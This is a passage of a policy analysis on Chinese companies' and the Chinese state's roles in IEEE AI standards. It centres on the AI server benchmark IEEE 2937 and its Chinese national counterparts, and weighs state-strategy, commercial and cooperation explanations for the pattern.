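A Chinese industry association had already published a standard, T/CESA 1169-2021, with nearly the same title as IEEE P2937. *Brief introduction to the Chip and System Research Working Group*, a page from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists the association standard among the group's achievements. It lists both IEEE P2937 and a Chinese specification on the same subject among the group's ongoing work. The group belongs to SAC/TC28/SC42, China's national AI standards subcommittee. Huawei leads the group, and its deputy leaders are the AI company Yitu and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

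The IEEE published its standard on 14 September 2022, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Performance Benchmarking for Artificial Intelligence Server Systems*. SESEC's *China's Efforts in Performance Benchmarking for AI Server Systems* reports that the draft of China's national version went out for public comment in April 2024, and that 24 companies agreed in June to work on the text and its testing tools. China issued the finished standard, *GB/T 45087-2024*, that November. Like IEEE standards, it is voluntary by default.

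SESEC treats the three documents as one specification published three times. It dates the first to 2019, but the year in the standard's number is 2021. It calls the project a trial of a "parallel approach", in which China develops a standard at home and through an international body at the same time. The texts may still differ in substance. The national standard's list of required references contains only a Chinese terminology standard, not IEEE 2937.

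Some people seem to work on both Chinese national standards and IEEE standards. *GB/T 45087-2024* lists Wang Waner and Cao Xiaoqi among its drafters and Huawei among its drafting organisations. The two drafters are very probably the Waner Wang and Xiaoqi Cao of Huawei who chair the C/AISC groups for P3193 and P3157.

P3142, C/AISC's unfinished project on training large models across many machines, is another case besides IEEE 2937. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Model and Algorithm Working Group* lists it as ongoing work. A professor at Beihang University leads that group, with deputies from Baidu and the AI company Megvii. This connects Baidu to the project but doesn't show that Baidu proposed or led it.

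The two work plans are good evidence of coordination, because groups inside a national committee counted IEEE projects as part of their own programme. They are much weaker evidence of state direction. Huawei, which led the group that listed P2937, could have added the project for commercial reasons as easily as a ministry could have assigned it. An official instruction to start P2937, or public money tied to it, would help settle whether the state directed it, but neither has come to light. As with WeBank's guides, the full text of IEEE 2937 should at least name the drafters and balloters.

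The title of an IEEE project on cloud-based deep learning chips resembles that of T/CESA 1119-2020, another of the Huawei-led group's achievements. A similar title is weaker evidence of a connection than a work plan. The IEEE project specifically concerns computer vision, and no known document connects the two.

### State strategy, company interest or technical cooperation

People who see a state strategy behind Chinese participation can point to many official documents. *Strategic technology competition revisited* (Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, 2025) examines the aims and methods of 38 documents, found by searching a legal database for Chinese policies on AI standardisation and following the references in them. Half of the documents aim to make Chinese standards international, and one proposes doing this through overseas construction contracts and equipment exports. The paper also reports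 that the government pays firms rewards for outstanding contributions to international standards.

Such documents show what officials want, but not why a company started a particular IEEE project. Zhu and colleagues mention the IEEE only in passing, in connection with Wi-Fi and the restrictions on Huawei in 2019. One of the policies they quote calls for more Chinese influence in three other bodies: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Eighteen of the 38 documents call for a larger role for companies and markets. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the state now mostly coordinates and guides, while firms take more of the lead.

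Zhu (2024), in *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, reached a similar conclusion by reading policy documents and mapping the national committees that work on AI. The paper covers China's domestic system, not the IEEE, and describes the approach as "enterprise-led and state-guided". The drafters of *GB/T 45087-2024* include state-owned companies such as China Southern Power Grid and China Railway Construction, so Zhu's finding that only research institutes and private companies had drafted the national AI standards is no longer true, and may never have been true.

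Still, commercial motives explain IEEE 2937 well. Huawei sells AI chips and servers in competition with Nvidia, and the Chinese specification's drafters were unhappy with existing benchmarks, including the widely used MLPerf. According to SESEC, they objected that tests based on public models and data give too little information about servers for industries such as finance, and that the tests measure only steady running. The IEEE was also two years faster than the national system. Huawei's *Performance/Accuracy Test Tool* documentation shows that the company's software for running AI models supports AISBench, a testing tool that shares its name with the national subcommittee's benchmarking group. Prestige is harder to document as a motive, although Ant Group's technology account called one IEEE standard a milestone for the company.

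Western companies compete over benchmarks too. In March 2022, six months before IEEE 2937 came out, the benchmarking organisation SPEC (2022) announced a committee to write its own machine learning tests. Its members included AMD, Dell, Intel, Nvidia and the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur, Intel and AMD later helped draft China's national standard, so Chinese and American companies worked on both.

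The main objection to the commercial reading is that Chinese companies and the Chinese state are hard to separate. The government has picked 23 companies for a "national AI team". Each builds a shared platform for one field of AI and gets access to public resources, such as medical data or roads for testing cars. Four of the eight Chinese companies with people on C/AISC are on the team, namely Alibaba, Huawei, Midea and China Mobile, which is also state-owned. But as Zhu and colleagues point out, the government mostly chose companies that already led their fields. Such companies would probably be active in standards anyway.

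Von Ingersleben‐Seip (2023) offers a third reading, with less emphasis on rivalry. In *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, she argues that technical experts from rival countries readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. She attributes the difference to who an organisation's members are, which issues they discuss and how they bargain. In her abstract, she describes the supporting evidence as preliminary and doesn't name the IEEE.

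The server benchmark partly fits her argument. The Chinese subsidiaries of Intel and AMD are among the drafters of the national standard, and SESEC reports that Nvidia also took part, although it is not on the published list of drafters. But all three sell to Chinese customers and would want a say in any test those customers might use, which could be reason enough to cooperate.

Generative AI risk is a harder case for her argument because it mixes technical and political questions. Alibaba chairs P3511, C/AISC's project on the subject. China also leads a document on it at ISO and IEC, and Alibaba Cloud staff both contribute to that document and are the main drafters of a proposed Chinese standard, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). At the meeting in December 2025, an Alibaba expert said the Chinese version would borrow the international framework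 but change the specifications substantially to suit China. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish it before the international one. The same company can therefore cooperate on an international text while writing different rules for its home market, which also fits poorly with the idea that China simply exports its standards.

Taking part in a standards body does not automatically bring control of it. In *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, Baron and Kanevskaia compiled attendance and leadership data for three bodies: 3GPP, which writes mobile phone standards, the Internet Engineering Task Force, and the IEEE's Wi-Fi group, 802.11. The Chinese share of attendees had grown in all three, but Westerners were still a large majority, and the Chinese share of working group chairs was well below the Chinese share of attendees. Huawei, however, had become the largest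 single source of attendees in each body and, like other large companies, held a disproportionately large share of chairs.

This is the only one of the four studies with data on an IEEE group, but Wi-Fi is a poor guide to C/AISC. Wi-Fi standards are individual projects in an established field with many large Western companies. Most C/AISC projects are entity projects, in which organisations hold the votes, and most of the chairs whose employers are known work for Chinese companies. Baron and Kanevskaia classify the IEEE as a "democracy of experts", which does not describe entity projects.

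On the available evidence, company interest best explains IEEE 2937, with the state encouraging the work and a national committee tracking it. A state-run campaign should leave traces that company interest would not, such as projects with no commercial value to their sponsors, or Chinese companies voting together against their own interests. There is no public evidence of either in C/AISC, but hardly any of its voting records are public.

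### Who uses the standards

Leading a project brings little influence if nobody uses the standard. The best evidence of uptake so far is for WeBank's guide to federated learning, IEEE 3652.1. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has a record justifying a reference to the guide in its own work. The record describes the guide as useful for understanding how federated systems work and what managing them requires. It also lists 11 terms defined in the guide, including "data owner", "coordinator" and "auditor", so some of the guide's vocabulary may spread through ITU documents.

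That influence is real but modest. A reference does not oblige anyone to follow the guide, and it is unclear who proposed this one. Chinese companies are also active in the ITU. Baron and Kanevskaia note that someone affiliated with Huawei has chaired its study group on multimedia, which covers AI. So the reference could reflect Chinese participation in both organisations more than independent demand for the guide.

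There is less evidence that IEEE 2937 is used. It is listed in several catalogues, including the AI Standards Hub's, the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and StandICT.eu, a European database that files it under "Web 4.0 and virtual worlds". A listing shows only that someone recorded the standard. The same caution applies to the International AI Standards Exchange, a new online repository that, according to IEEE (2025), includes more than 100 of IEEE's AI standards. The ITU's *Hardware & Computing Power Benchmark* page shows that it also has its own benchmarks for AI chips and computing clusters. The chip benchmark dates from 2020, before IEEE 2937 came out.

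There seems to be no public evidence that any government requires IEEE 2937 in law or procurement, or that Western companies publish results under it. In China, a buyer who wanted an official test could now cite the national standard instead of IEEE 2937. AISBench is not limited to Chinese products, since it works with Nvidia's Triton software as well as Huawei's, but this does not show that Western companies use it.

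Trade law also gives some standards influence. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade calls on countries to base their regulations on international standards, so a standard with that status can shape rules in many countries at once. The agreement does not list the bodies that qualify. According to *The geopolitics of digital standards* (Teleanu, 2021), governments and companies generally take it to mean ISO, the IEC and the ITU, and many concentrate on those three for this reason. Teleanu describes the IEEE as "quasi-formal". Companies may still make an IEEE standard important by adopting it, as they did with Wi-Fi, but a government under pressure to follow international standards would have less reason to choose it than a standard from one of those three bodies.

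### The alternative at ISO and IEC

The main formal committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, whose members are countries. Each national body works out a position at home and has one vote, so China has the same vote as any other full member, however many companies it has in the field. In a C/AISC entity project, ten Chinese companies can have ten votes, subject to the dominance rule. The IEEE's system favors countries with many interested companies, but it gives their governments no vote as such and no formal way to make the companies agree.

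China is also well established in SC 42, where more than 100 Chinese experts were registered in December 2025, according to SESEC. They led two of its five working groups, on data and on computational approaches. They had also led the writing of six published documents and were leading work on five more. If the Chinese government's main aim is to shape other countries' regulations, SC 42 is more useful than C/AISC because its standards have a stronger position in trade law. C/AISC better suits a company that wants a published international standard quickly and can find a few other organisations to support it.

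### Government policy

MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), issued with three other government bodies, call for China to write more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026 and to take part in at least 20 international ones. The international target does not specify whether IEEE standards count. If they do, companies have an extra reason to start C/AISC projects, since an entity project needs few members. But SESEC's account of the national subcommittee's international work in 2025 covers only ISO and IEC, which suggests that the IEEE is a secondary concern.

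The domestic programme is much larger than the international target. It had grown from 280 planned standards in July 2025 to 344 by December. Chinese officials described a move towards a "closed-loop" system, in which China would supply its own chips, models and tests. An IEEE benchmark would matter less than a national one in such a system.

Zhu and colleagues compare the AI action plans that the United States and China published in July 2025. The American plan includes measures to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies and recommends work on standards to help American organisations adopt AI and to secure data centres. The Chinese plan favours dialogue between national standards bodies and more support for developing countries. Zhu and colleagues report no measure in either plan aimed at the IEEE.

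The IEEE has little direct role in the EU's approach to AI standards. Under the AI Act, the main EU law on AI, the European Commission asks European standards bodies to write "harmonised" standards. Once the Commission has listed one, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An IEEE standard does not have this effect unless a European body adopts it and the Commission lists the result. Leading a C/AISC project would therefore, by itself, give a Chinese company little influence over how firms comply with the AI Act.

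American export controls affect the IEEE more directly than any of these plans, and they have become more permissive about standards work since 2019. In June 2025, SPEC (2025) announced that the government had clarified its rules for companies on the Entity List after SPEC lobbied for the change. SPEC also invited back the companies it had excluded.
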